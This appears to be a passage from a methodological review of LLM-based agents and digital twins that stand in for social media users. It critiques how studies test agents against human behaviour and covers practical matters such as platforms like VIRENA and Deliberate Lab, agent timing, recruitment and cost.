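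The nudges worked on the twins, but neither made a reliable difference to the real participants. Among the twins, judging accuracy widened the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines by 0.61 points on a six-point scale, and the question about importance widened it by 0.44. A platform that had tested the nudges only on twins would have adopted a measure that had no reliable effect on how people share this kind of news.

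The ratings were also distributed differently. Many people chose the bottom of the scale, meaning they were extremely unlikely to share the headline, while twins clustered around the middle. This difference doesn't show in averages, but it could be serious in a simulated network. Most real users don't share most of the stories they see, so a network of twins that are moderately willing to share might spread a story that would die out among people.

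For the second study, 300 people and their twins each rated 18 made-up combinations of headline, source, type of content, political leaning and number of likes. The researchers estimated how far each feature could move a person's rating on a seven-point scale:

| Feature | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| Source | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Number of likes | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Political leaning | 0.33 | 0.70 |
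| Type of content | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Likes affected the twins' ratings two and a half times as much as the people's. Almost all twins (99%) rated articles with 2,000 likes above those with 20, whereas people were split nearly evenly. Twins also favoured trustworthy sources and liberal articles. People made no clear distinction between sources and slightly favoured conservative articles.

The figures for people probably contain more noise than the twins' figures. Each figure is the gap between someone's best-rated and worst-rated version of a feature, and inconsistent ratings widen that gap, so the main result may be partly an artefact. The result for likes is more reliable, because the twins had the larger gap even though their ratings were more consistent.

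When the researchers asked the twins how important each feature was, the twins rated the number of likes lowest, at 2.19 out of 7, so asking them about their habits would not have revealed the problem. Anyone who plans to put twins in a feed with visible like counts should test them with different counts on the same post, since a few early likes could start a cascade that would not happen among people.

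### Twins reading a feed

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on a task closer to using an actual feed. The researchers surveyed 204 Americans about their backgrounds, values, hobbies and important life events, and built a GPT-4o agent from each person's answers. The participants and their twins then saw the same 30 posts and could like, dislike, comment on or share them.

The totals were similar. People gave each post an average of 2.17 more likes and 0.80 more shares than the twins did, while the twins wrote 1.87 more comments. Only the difference in shares was statistically significant.

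Liu and colleagues compare engagement totals for each post but don't compare each twin with the person it represents. Their test therefore can't support their conclusion that the agents accurately model individual engagement.

The group comparison is also less reassuring than it looks. With only 30 posts, it could miss a fairly large difference. When the researchers split the sample into 52 demographic groups, 14 of them differed significantly from their twins in likes, comments or shares. Chance alone would produce about seven such groups if the three measures were independent. This suggests that some of the differences are real, although the test can't identify which ones.

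In *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers*, Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,511 people in Serbia, recorded their reactions to posts, and had 27 language models predict each person's reactions from their survey answers. According to *Can you out-predict the AI?*, an interactive summary of the study, each person reacted to 56 posts and the models made 6.85 million predictions.

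In the first part, the agents chose among like, dislike, comment, share and no reaction, and were right 70.7% of the time. That number is hard to judge by itself because a program that always predicted "no reaction" could also do well if most people ignored most posts.

The second part therefore allowed only like or dislike and used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is ordinary correlation applied to choices between two options. The agents scored 0.29, clearly better than chance, but a simple text classifier scored 0.36. The classifier used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that are common everywhere. It relied only on the words in the survey profile and the post, with no other model of the person.

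Unlike the agents, the classifier had learned from real reactions, which gave it an important advantage. Bojic and colleagues point out that agents need no such training, so researchers can use them on a new topic straight away. Once some real reactions are available, though, the classifier is cheaper and better.

The MCC of 0.29 and the mega-study's correlation of 0.197 probably measure different things, so the higher number may not mean better predictions. Predictions across many posts can succeed because some posts are popular with almost everyone. A model can often predict correctly that someone will like a photo of a rescued dog without any information about that person. Consistent with this explanation, *Can you out-predict the AI?* reports that richer personas barely helped, while the choice of model changed accuracy by 13 percentage points.

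The agents also predicted reactions to negative posts less accurately than reactions to positive ones (54.8% versus 67.9%), which would make them less reliable for studying hostility or backlash.

### When a twin is worth its cost

A demographic persona costs almost nothing to write, but a Twin-2K-500 profile takes 145 minutes of a participant's time. At the $12 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid, that comes to $29 a person, or $14,500 for 500 twins. Participants must also consent to being imitated.

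Full profiles are also expensive to run. Each has about 128,000 characters, or roughly 32,000 tokens, which adds up to 160 million tokens over 5,000 turns. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long worked about as well, so researchers can avoid most of this expense.

A confederate doesn't need to match a real person, so building one as a digital twin would waste money. Twins are also hard to justify for predicting typical answers on a new topic, since 14 demographic facts gave practically the same accuracy as answers to 500 questions.

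The case for digital twins is stronger when a study depends on differences between its participants and their profiles cover the subject. In the mega-study, predictions of how far people felt a lack of control over their lives had a correlation with their actual answers of 0.105 for demographic agents and 0.555 for full twins. The full twins' profiles contained hundreds of answers about personality, some of which were presumably related to that feeling. By the same reasoning, a year of someone's reactions to political posts should predict their next reaction better than another personality test would. Researchers who already have relevant data, as the German panel does for work and family life, also avoid the largest cost.

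In the mega-study, twins' answers correlated with people's answers about as well as predictions from XGBoost, a simpler statistical model, trained on 180 people who had taken the new study. Training it on 75 people was enough to match the twins' accuracy. A researcher who can recruit a couple of hundred participants may therefore do as well with such a model, or could combine the human and twin answers in one estimate. Twins have their clearest advantage before anyone has taken the new study, for example in choosing which of 20 posts to try on people first.

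Before paying for full profiles, a researcher can run a pilot that builds both a demographic agent and a twin of each participant, then compare how well each predicts that person's reactions to held-out posts. The pilot needs many posts because, with 100 people and a single post, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.1 in either direction, twice the gain from full profiles in the mega-study.

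## Testing agents against human behaviour

A pilot of that kind checks whether a twin reacts to posts as one person would. Claims about a whole simulated platform, for example that a new feed would get more people reading the news, need other evidence as well. Researchers can compare agents with people at four levels:

| Level | What researchers compare | Agents that need to match |
|---|---|---|
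| Single messages | An agent's comment and the comment a real person wrote under the same post | Twins that write; confederates, but only in style |
| Engagement patterns | How often agents and people read, like, reply or share, and which posts they choose | Stand-ins; confederates whose activity participants can see |
| Network patterns | Who follows whom, and how attention is spread across the platform | Stand-ins in agent-only simulations |
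| Effects of an intervention | How far the same change to the platform shifts agents and people | Stand-ins used to predict the result of an experiment |

Agents can behave like people in one respect but not in another. Agents that write ordinary comments but react to whatever post comes first will pass a test of their writing, yet be useless for comparing ranking rules. Agents whose comments are stilted might still respond to a warning label as much as people do. The test should therefore measure the behaviour that the study's conclusion depends on.

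A score should also be compared with a baseline, such as the score that random answers got in the Columbia mega-study. Several of the results below look different once we work out what a program with no understanding of people would have scored.

### Single messages

In *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) tested whether a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, could reproduce what particular X users had written about American and German politics. In one task, the model received a politician's name, party and a topic, and wrote a post. In the other, it received an ordinary user's earlier replies and wrote that user's reply to a new post. They compared prompting alone with fine-tuning on real posts and replies. They measured shared words and phrases with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1, and compared lengths by dividing the length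 of the generated text by that of the real one.

| Task | BLEU, prompted | BLEU, fine-tuned | Length, prompted | Length, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 | 0.085 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| English replies | 0.019 | 0.239 | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| German posts | 0.009 | 0.025 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| German replies | 0.005 | 0.021 | 1.96 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuning helped most with English replies. German replies went from twice the right length to about a fifth too short, and their wording stayed far from the originals. Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should run a simulation only in the setting where they fitted and tested its agents, and the gap between the two languages supports that advice well. They also conclude that realistic agents require fine-tuning, but they used a model of 3 billion parameters, and a larger one might do much better from a prompt. They kept only the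 most active users, so even the English result applies to unusually talkative people.

Three of the same researchers worked on *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, which tests models on a task called Conditioned Comment Prediction. A model is given up to 29 of a user's past replies, along with the posts they answered, and must write the user's next reply. The researchers tested three models of about 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral) in English, German and Luxembourgish. For each language, they fine-tuned the models on 3,800 users and tested them on 650 others. To score each generated reply, they converted it and the real reply into vectors and measured the distance between them, from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

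These are the English results for Llama 3.1:

| Information about the user | Distance, prompted | Distance, fine-tuned | Length, prompted | Length, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Written biography | 0.513 | 0.407 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Past replies | 0.428 | 0.399 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With prompting alone, past replies were much more useful than a biography. A model given only a biography wrote replies nearly five times too long, so the researchers strongly advise against this method, which many simulations use. About five past replies were enough to correct the length.

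The fine-tuned model that had no information about the user achieved a distance of 0.418, slightly better than the prompted model with both a biography and past replies. It had learned how people on X reply in general. Adding everything known about the user improved the distance only to 0.397, so about nine tenths of the total improvement (0.197 of 0.218) required no personal information. This result is more encouraging for researchers who need a confederate with a natural style than for those building a digital twin.

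In one example, someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, and the real user laughed and replied, "Story of my life." The prompted model wrote, "That is annoying." The fine-tuned model wrote, "You should be grateful you have a job," a believable reply on X but the opposite of what the user felt.

In German, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 corrected the length but barely changed the distance (0.509 to 0.504). In Luxembourgish, the distance grew from 0.579 to 0.605. Language may not be the only reason for the difference, since the Luxembourgish comments came from a moderated news site instead of X.

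A distance of 0.397 is hard to judge without knowing how much one person's answers to the same post vary from day to day. They might vary quite a lot, and a model can't reasonably be expected to come closer to a person's answer than that person would on another day.

### Engagement patterns

Most people ignore most posts, so a simulation must also reproduce when people don't reply. Münker and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether a user would reply to a post. In English, it correctly identified 97.4% of the posts that users had answered and 97.2% of those they had ignored. In German, the figures were 78% and 63%.

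The seemingly near-perfect English result comes from a test in which users had replied to half the posts, far more than they would in a real feed. If a user answers one post in 100, then out of 10,000 posts the classifier would correctly pick 97 of the 100 that the user answered, but also about 277 of the 9,900 that the user ignored. The simulated user would reply about 374 times instead of 100, mostly to posts that the real person ignored. A researcher who plans to use such a classifier should therefore test it on answered and ignored posts in the proportions found in a real feed.

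Agents can also be too active when the language model decides whether they act. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* simulates Twitter users reading a feed of 40 posts. Its agents liked, shared, commented or followed someone in 98.8% of the feeds analysed. The researchers excluded 1,165 of the original 15,000 agents because they never did anything, but the figure is still 91% with them included. By comparison, 19% of the human participants in Donkers and Ziegler's polarization study took no action in ten minutes.

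In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated a network modelled on the Chinese platform Weibo, with 558 agents that ran on Qwen-8B and had profiles based on real users. They varied the number of posts in the feed and the information in the prompt about other users' habits, then checked whether agents behaved as theories of human attention and social influence predict. Depending on the condition, agents read without reacting in 73% to 98% of cases. The researchers had no human results to compare with, so the study tests agreement with theory.

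One prediction was that people react to a smaller share of posts when they see more of them. Agents did so too, but so would a simple program that always reacts to exactly one post. In a feed of n posts, the odds that the program reacts to any particular post are 1 to (n − 1), which is 6 ÷ (n − 1) times the odds in a feed of 7 posts.

| Posts in the feed | Agents' odds of reacting to a post, relative to 7 posts | Same odds for a program that always picks one post |
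|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The agents' odds are for posts that nobody had reacted to yet, in the condition that mentioned no habits. These odds are consistent with the theory of limited attention, but a program with a fixed quota of reactions could also produce them.

Agents reacted far more to posts that already had many likes and shares. The researchers read this as a bandwagon effect, but it could also have arisen because all 558 agents ran on the same model. A post that appealed to the first ten agents would probably have appealed to the next ten even with the counts hidden. Showing the same post with randomly chosen counts would distinguish between these explanations. The twins in the Columbia mega-study gave such counts far more weight than people did, so even if the bandwagon effect is real in agents, it could be larger than in people.

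The prompt's description of other users strongly affected how agents reacted. When the prompt put likes at about 80% of reactions, at least 93% of the agents' reactions were likes. When it described reposting as typical and 90% of shared posts as plain reposts, reposts rose from almost nothing to between 62% and 83% of reactions. Peng and colleagues point out that agents did not simply reproduce the stated percentages, but the shift still came from wording the researchers had added as a treatment. Anyone who adds similar wording to make agents more realistic can't then count the resulting pattern as evidence of realism.

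### Whole networks

In a critical review, Larooij and Törnberg, who also simulated platform reforms in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, call validation the central challenge for such simulations. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* cites the review in arguing that many researchers settle for weak checks, such as asking human raters whether the output seems plausible or comparing a few overall statistics.

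Their own simulation shows how hard it is to do better. To support it, they showed that the simulated platform reproduced known problems of real ones, including partisan clustering and a small elite that receives most of the attention. They then tried several reforms and found modest improvements at best.

Reproducing a known pattern is worthwhile, because a simulated platform without partisan clusters would be a poor place to test ways of reducing them. But very different processes can produce the same pattern. Attention becomes concentrated even in a simulation without a language model if new users tend to follow accounts that already have many followers. Partisan clusters can come from the persona prompts. Michailidis and colleagues found that deleting a few sentences from these prompts brought a divided network close to a real benchmark. A reform that changes why people follow one another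 could fail in the simulation because the agents follow for other reasons. The disappointing results are a reason not to expect too much from any single reform, but they are weak evidence of how much a reform would achieve on a real platform.

A stronger test would make the same change to a real platform and a simulated one. For example, Meta's experiments around the 2020 election gave some users a chronological feed. If simulating that change produced effects similar to those Meta found, the simulation's predictions about untried reforms would deserve more trust.

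Münker and colleagues add that a simulated network can misrepresent both the users' behaviour and the platform's rules for selecting posts. They recommend measuring each error and reporting both figures with any finding. Their tests cover only the users' behaviour. Errors in the platform's rules may be harder to measure because commercial platforms keep their ranking rules mostly secret.

### Three ways to promote news

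*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* goes further than most of the work above by comparing the size of a simulated effect with that of a real one. It studies how a platform could interest users in reliable news. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each had only a name, username, age, gender and level of education. At each step, an agent's feed contained real tweets, about one in 80 of them from a news outlet unless the researchers added more.

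The researchers assigned agents at random to five conditions and analysed the 13,835 that acted at least once. They counted each like, comment, repost or follow as an engagement.

| Condition | Change to the feed | News engagements per step | News as a share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts | They replace two posts at random positions | 0.227 | 7.6% |
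| Celebrity | The same two posts, shown as if verified celebrities had written them | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts | They replace four posts at random positions | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| News first | The same two posts, moved to first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Putting two news posts first produced 60 times as much engagement with news as the control feed, and seven times as much as putting the same posts in random places.

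For a human comparison, the researchers used an earlier field experiment that nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. Participants whose recommendations contained more news also watched more of it. The two experiments differed in how much news they added, so the researchers divided each effect by its dose:

gain per point of exposure = rise in news share of engagement ÷ rise in news share of the feed

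For YouTube, engagement means videos watched and the feed means recommendations.

| | Rise in feed share | Rise in engagement share | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube users | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |
| Agents, two news posts | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four news posts | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |

An agent that chose posts at random would score 1.0, although the researchers call this convergence remarkable. News made up 1.29% of the control feed and 6.22% of the feed with two added posts, an increase of 4.93 percentage points. A random agent engages with news as often as news appears, so the news share of its engagement would rise by the same amount. Dividing one increase by the other gives 1 for any number of added posts.

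Only the part above 1 reflects any interest in news. That part is 0.36 for people. For agents, it is 0.33 in one condition and 0.11 in the condition with four news posts, which had the dose closest to YouTube's. The 0.11 is less than a third of the human figure.

The human figure also depends on how the dose is calculated. The YouTube researchers reported a difference of 8.73 points in recommendations. The simulation team sensibly recalculated it as 11.99 from the public data, so that exposure and viewing covered the same people and days. But with the published figure, the human gain would have been 1.87 per point, well above either result for agents.

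The behaviours also differ, since people watched videos while the agents liked or shared posts. YouTube adjusts its recommendations to what people watch, so some of the extra exposure may have resulted from their interest in news, whereas the simulated feeds did not adapt to the agents. Adding news increased engagement with news among both people and agents, but this would also happen if they chose content at random.

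### Top of the feed or start of the prompt?

No comparable human experiment exists for the largest effect, which came from putting news first. The size of this effect may be largely due to the way a language model reads. The software gave each agent all 40 posts as one long text, and the agent returned all its reactions at once. In the control condition, 70% of engagements went to the first three posts. Agents engaged with 85% of ordinary posts in first place, but with 0.7% of those in eleventh place or below.

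Almost any post did well in first place. In the control feed, ordinary posts in that position received an average of 0.99 actions and news posts received 0.94. When the researchers deliberately moved news to first place, it received 1.15. The agents do not seem to have had much unmet interest in news. They reacted to whatever came first, which in this condition was news.

People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, so the direction of the effect is probably right. But people scroll, get bored and leave, whereas later posts may have less influence on a language model because models often handle the parts of a long input unequally. The researchers acknowledge this problem and advise caution about the size of the effect.

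Researchers could test this by numbering the posts by their rank in the feed but shuffling their order in the prompt. If agents still preferred the posts numbered 1 to 3, they would be responding to rank, whereas a preference for whichever posts the prompt listed first would come from the format. Researchers could also send posts in batches of three or four, as a phone screen shows them, and let the agent decide whether to keep scrolling.

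The celebrity result has a similar weakness. The researchers told every agent in its prompt that it might see posts from celebrities marked as verified. Users of a real platform get no such hint, so the agents may have noticed the celebrities partly because of the prompt.

### The Facebook voting experiment, repeated with agents

On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, researchers showed voting messages to 61 million Facebook users. A reminder to vote had a detectable effect on turnout only when it also showed friends who had voted. Shirani and Bayati (2025) repeated the experiment with 20,000 agents in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*. They took demographic profiles from census data and connections from a real Twitter network, matched the two at random, and let the agents revise whom they followed. Agents with more education and more demanding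 jobs ran on GPT-4.1, and the others on its smaller versions, Mini and Nano.

The plain message read "VOTE OR BE SILENCED! One ballot = one voice. Use yours." The social message added the number of users who planned to vote and the ID numbers of up to six accounts the agent followed that had said they would vote. Some agents saw a message each time they were active during the 30 days before the election.

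The researchers ran the same network several times to separate the message's direct effects from those that spread between users. This isn't possible with a real election, which happens only once. The message reached every agent in some runs, none in others, and 20%, 40% or 80% of agents in the rest. The direct effect is the difference between agents who saw the message and those who didn't within a mixed run. The total effect is the difference between a run where every agent saw it and one where none did. Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives the spillover.

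| Effect of the social message | Facebook | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| Spillover | 280,000 votes, against 60,000 direct ones | 1.7 points |
| Spillover divided by direct effect | 4.7 | 0.4 |

The agents ranked the two messages in the correct order, but random guessing would do so half the time. The models' training data also probably included accounts of the Facebook experiment, since it is one of the best known in the field.

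The simulated direct effect was ten times too large, and the spillover was far too small in proportion. The second error may be worse in practice. On Facebook, most of the extra votes came through friends, so a campaign would have good reason to reach people with many close contacts. Someone relying on the simulation would expect most of the benefit to come from the people who saw the message themselves.

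In Kwok (2025), *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over*, Shirani explains that agents give the message their full attention, while a person may see a friend's post about football and forget the election. Agents also have no offline contact, and a spouse's vote may matter more than a user number on a list. The longer exposure is another possible reason, and the easiest to test, because the researchers could show the message only on election day, as Facebook did.

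The researchers also wrote instructions into the prompt that limit what the simulation can show. They told agents that they were more likely to engage with posts near the top of the feed and with posts that users they followed had liked or answered, and that they should prefer likes and reply very rarely. Those patterns would appear whether or not the model had learned anything about social influence. On election day, the researchers reminded each agent of its last stated likelihood of voting and asked it to decide with that in mind. This instruction made stated intentions and votes give similar results, so the similarity does not support Shirani and Bayati's suggestion that intentions are a reliable proxy for voting.

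### Twelve classic experiments

Agents can match human results in a single experiment by luck, so it is better to test them on several. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 well-known studies of individual thinking, strategic games and social behaviour, with original samples ranging from a few dozen people to more than 2,100. Agents receive the same instructions and face the same conditions as the human participants, and the software analyses the agents' answers with the original statistical tests.

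The benchmark uses two scores because an agent can show the right effect at the wrong size, as in the voting simulation. One score compares effect sizes. The other gives the probability that the human and agent data support the same conclusion:

agreement = p(human) × p(agent) + (1 − p(human)) × (1 − p(agent))

Here p is the probability, given the data, that an effect exists. If p is 0.9 for people and 0.2 for agents, agreement is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If p is 0.5 for people, agreement is 0.5 whatever the value for agents, so agents are neither rewarded nor penalised when the human result is inconclusive. The full version also penalises agents that show an effect in the opposite direction to the human one.

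Liu and colleagues tested ten models, using four ways of describing the participant to each. The agents' agreement with human behaviour was limited and inconsistent. The description mattered a great deal, but more elaborate descriptions were not consistently better. Agents' behaviour also tended to cluster at two extremes, while people's had a single peak.

None of the 12 studies is an experiment on a social feed, so the benchmark can't show that agents are reliable substitutes for people in one. It also probably overstates how closely agents match people. The team chose famous effects that other researchers had replicated, so that the human results would be dependable, but those effects are also the most likely to appear in a model's training data. Limited agreement even on these effects is a bad sign for less familiar questions.

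### Agents as a pilot

Most researchers who run these simulations do not propose replacing human participants. The team behind the news simulation presents it as a piloting tool. In Kwok's article, Bayati similarly suggests running thousands of virtual experiments and then trying the promising candidates in the real world.

Agents can help researchers choose which designs to test on people even when the simulated effects are the wrong size. Suppose a team has ten designs and the budget to test only three on people. If it picks three at random, it has a 30% chance of including the best one. Agents that raised that chance to 50% would be well worth the cost, even if they exaggerated every effect tenfold.

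The reply is weaker when the errors favour one kind of design over another. Agents that react mainly to the first few posts will rank any design that reorders the feed above any design that changes a label further down. Agents with weak ties to one another will undervalue designs that work through friends. A pilot with such errors could do worse than 30%, and the team wouldn't notice because it would never test the designs that the agents rejected.

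A cheap safeguard is to include one of the rejected designs in the human trial. If it does as well as the favourites, the pilot's ranking is suspect. The news team also proposes publishing the agents' predictions before running the human experiment. This would rule out that the model had remembered the result, and would be a much stronger test than agreement with an already published experiment.

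### Whether newer models close the gaps

Most of these tests used models that were small or well behind the leading models of late 2026: Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen-8B, GPT-4o-mini and the GPT-4.1 family. The tests' exact figures may not apply to a simulation built today.

The available evidence does not suggest that newer or larger models are automatically more realistic. In HumanStudy-Bench, larger models did not reliably agree better with people, and neither did simple combinations of several models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better than GPT-4.1 at imitating individuals in the Columbia mega-study. In the discussions run by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, agents on Claude Sonnet 5 kept far more of their disagreement than agents on Sonnet 4.5, but agents on GPT-5.6 Sol kept much less than agents on GPT-4.1.

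I expect stronger models to close some gaps with human behaviour but not others. A stronger model should read a feed of 40 posts more evenly and follow instructions about style more closely. It may also be more attentive and better informed than the people it is supposed to represent, and its training data will cover more published experiments. Greater ability alone won't make it overlook an election message, as a person thinking about football might.

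Before running a full experiment, researchers can check a new model by giving it only the control feed. They can then see how often it reacts to none of the posts, how its reactions decline from the first post to the last, and whether shuffling the posts in the prompt changes which ones it likes. If agents react to nearly every feed, or if most of their likes depend on the order of posts in the prompt, a test of a new ranking rule is not worth running until researchers fix the problem.

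## Running agents live: timing, cost and scale

An agent that passes these checks still has to work in a live session, where people wait for its replies and nobody can edit them.

### A session in VIRENA

VIRENA, which Hoes and colleagues built at the University of Zurich, lets researchers set up such a session in a web browser. This is how its October 2026 version would handle a study that puts four people and two agents in each group and tests whether automatic warnings calm an argument about immigration.

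The researcher first chooses an interface that copies Instagram, Facebook, Reddit, X, WhatsApp or Messenger, and sets the session length. Each condition is a "scenario" with its own posts, agents and moderation rules. This study needs two scenarios, identical except that one has a rule against insults.

Every scripted post has an author, a text, a starting number of likes and a delay, which sets how many seconds after the start the post appears. For each agent, the researcher writes a persona, picks a model and selects the events that trigger a reply, such as a participant's post. After a trigger, the agent waits for a set time, or for a random time up to that maximum, before replying.

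A moderation rule can match keywords or text patterns, or use a language model to judge each message. When it finds a match, it flags the message, deletes it or shows a warning on the participant's screen. It can also ban people after a set number of violations. Rules can cover participants, agents or both. In this study, the rule should cover only participants, because if it also deleted the agents' insults, participants in the two conditions would read different arguments.

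Participants open a link and enter a waiting room that shows how many people have arrived and how much time is left. The session starts when the room is full, or when time runs out, provided the minimum number has arrived. VIRENA assigns the whole group to one scenario at random and keeps the numbers balanced across scenarios. Researchers who want to assign people individually can set the group size to one, or use survey software to send each person to the link for a particular scenario.

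Afterwards, the researcher exports every post, comment and message with its time, the item it replies to and its source (participant, agent, moderator, script or system). A log records when each participant saw each item. Other files contain clicks, time spent on each post, and likes, including likes that participants later withdrew.

### Timed group tasks in Deliberate Lab

*Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform, developed mainly at Google DeepMind and built around group tasks instead of feeds. An experiment is a series of stages, such as a survey, a timed chat, a vote and a payment. Agents can join as group members or mediate a single stage.

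The platform's lobby helps researchers form groups. In an experiment on gender and leadership, the software sorted 1,000 people from a lobby into 250 groups, each with two men and two other participants. The groups discussed a survival problem and elected a leader, whose performance determined their pay. That experiment had no agents, but in another, 300 people negotiated in groups of three, and each person had a private AI assistant.

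Researchers can see which participants have become inactive, send them an attention check, and replace them if necessary. In the platform's first 12 months, researchers removed participants in 393 of 9,195 entries, or about 4%. If each participant independently had that chance of being removed, 16% of groups of four would lose at least one member, not counting people who left on their own.

### Choosing a platform

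Several other systems can run agents. Slurk and its extension hivelab host group chats with bots. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates X and Reddit without human participants. *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turns a written description of almost any social situation into an agent-only simulation.

| Platform | Several people at once | Agents run by a language model | Format | Programming needed |
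|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman (original version) | No | No | Feed | Yes |
| Spark Social | No | Yes | Feed | Yes |
| Slurk and hivelab | Yes | Yes | Chat | Yes |
| Deliberate Lab | Yes | Yes | Chat and group tasks | No |
| VIRENA | Yes | Yes | Feed or chat | No |
| OASIS | No people | Yes | Feed | Yes |
| YuLan-OneSim | No people | Yes | Depends on the description | Some corrections |

Most of these entries come from a comparison by Hoes and colleagues, in which VIRENA has every feature listed, but they chose the features and did not include ranking rules. VIRENA shows posts in a fixed or random order, and its developers have not yet added ranking by popularity or personal interest. OASIS and Y Social, the platform twin by Rossetti and colleagues, have such rankings, but only agents use these platforms.

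No-code platforms also have limits. The negotiation study on Deliberate Lab needed a specially programmed stage. VIRENA's developers have not formally tested it with very large numbers of simultaneous users, so a team planning a big session should rehearse it first.

### Agents that talk too much

Deliberate Lab's agents initially answered nearly every message. To stop this, Qian and colleagues made the model state whether it should respond before the software posted anything. When several agents wanted to speak, the software picked one at random. Later, faster models replied so quickly that agents dominated the conversation.

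The team gave each agent a typing speed. At 40 words per minute, a 40-word reply takes a minute and a five-word reply takes under eight seconds. VIRENA's delay does not depend on a reply's length, so a long paragraph can arrive as quickly as a single word.

In later versions of Deliberate Lab, agents that type faster get to respond more often. If a researcher made the conservative agents type faster than the liberal ones, the conservatives would also get more turns.

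Agents that answer one another can keep going indefinitely. Suppose three agents share a thread and each answers every message from the other two. One message triggers two replies, those trigger four, and the tenth round contains 1,024 replies. If each agent answers only 40% of the time, a message triggers 0.8 replies on average, and the exchange averages 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 messages, including the first. Picking one speaker at a time prevents this exponential growth, but two agents can still take turns until the session ends.

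Hoes and colleagues recommend setting a spending limit with the model's provider, and note that a response delay slows exchanges between agents. A spending limit protects the budget, but reaching it disrupts the experiment because the agents stop replying to all participants. It is safer to let only human messages trigger replies, or to cap the number of agent replies in a row.

Such a cap also keeps agents' messages from greatly outnumbering those of human participants. If each human message draws one agent reply and agents never answer each other, people write half the messages, compared with 8% on Spark Social.

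Deliberate Lab's agents only react, so the conversation can also go silent if everyone waits for someone else to start. A few scripted posts at set times can restart it.

### Rooms that never fill

Suppose a room needs four people and stays open for five minutes after the first one arrives. If new people open the link at random, one every two minutes on average, the room will fill only 46% of the time. If one arrives every minute on average, it will fill 88% of the time.

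Lowering the minimum to three people would raise the first figure from 46% to 71%. But groups would then differ in size, so two agents would make up a third of some groups and 40% of others. Filling empty places with extra agents would be worse, because the share of agents would depend on how quickly people were being recruited that hour.

Inviting many people for a fixed time usually works better than leaving a link open all week. The researcher behind the leadership experiment praised Deliberate Lab for allowing 100 to 200 people to be invited at once. People who give up in a waiting room at least leave before seeing their condition, so their departure does not bias the comparison between conditions.

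### A model that changes mid-study

Providers update their models and eventually withdraw them. In an earlier price list, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, marked Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 as retired except on certain cloud services. A team that wants to repeat an experiment may no longer have access to the models its agents ran on.

To reduce the risk of a change during the experiment, Neubrander and colleagues ran all their Spark Social sessions within 24 hours. With 2,282 people spending 15 minutes each, an average of at least 24 people were in the app at once, and the agents had to write about one and a half items per second.

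If a group study needs weeks to fill its rooms, the provider may update the model before the study ends. Researchers can run all conditions side by side so that any update affects them equally. If the control group takes part in the first week and the treatment group in the second, an update between them could look like an effect of the treatment. Researchers can also request a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, and send it the same few test prompts every morning to check for changes. Running an open-weight model on the team's own computers avoids the problem, and Deliberate Lab supports this.

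### What the agents cost

Spark Social's agents wrote 126,318 posts and comments, about 55 per participant. If each item took 2,000 tokens of input and 50 tokens of output, the whole experiment would have used about 253 million input tokens and 6.3 million output tokens. The input for each item might consist of 650 tokens of instructions and persona and 1,350 tokens of earlier messages, or about 27 messages, half of what the agents write in one session.

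The table prices this at late-2026 rates. The input rates for the three larger models are calculated from Anthropic's current charges for repeated text, which are a stated fraction of the normal rate. Haiku's rate comes from LM Market Cap's *Anthropic API Pricing*. Output is priced at five times the input rate, Anthropic's usual ratio.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Input | Output | Total |
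|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $25 | $3 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $505 | $63 | $568 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $1,011 | $126 | $1,137 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $2,021 | $253 | $2,274 |

Neubrander and colleagues paid their participants $25,917 in total, including a small pilot study. The most expensive model here would add only 9% to that. Sonnet 5.5 would cost about 25 cents per participant.

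Costs rise if agents often call the model and then decide not to post. With five calls for every message posted, Sonnet's total would be about $2,600. Models that reason at length before answering also cost more, because providers charge for the reasoning as output.

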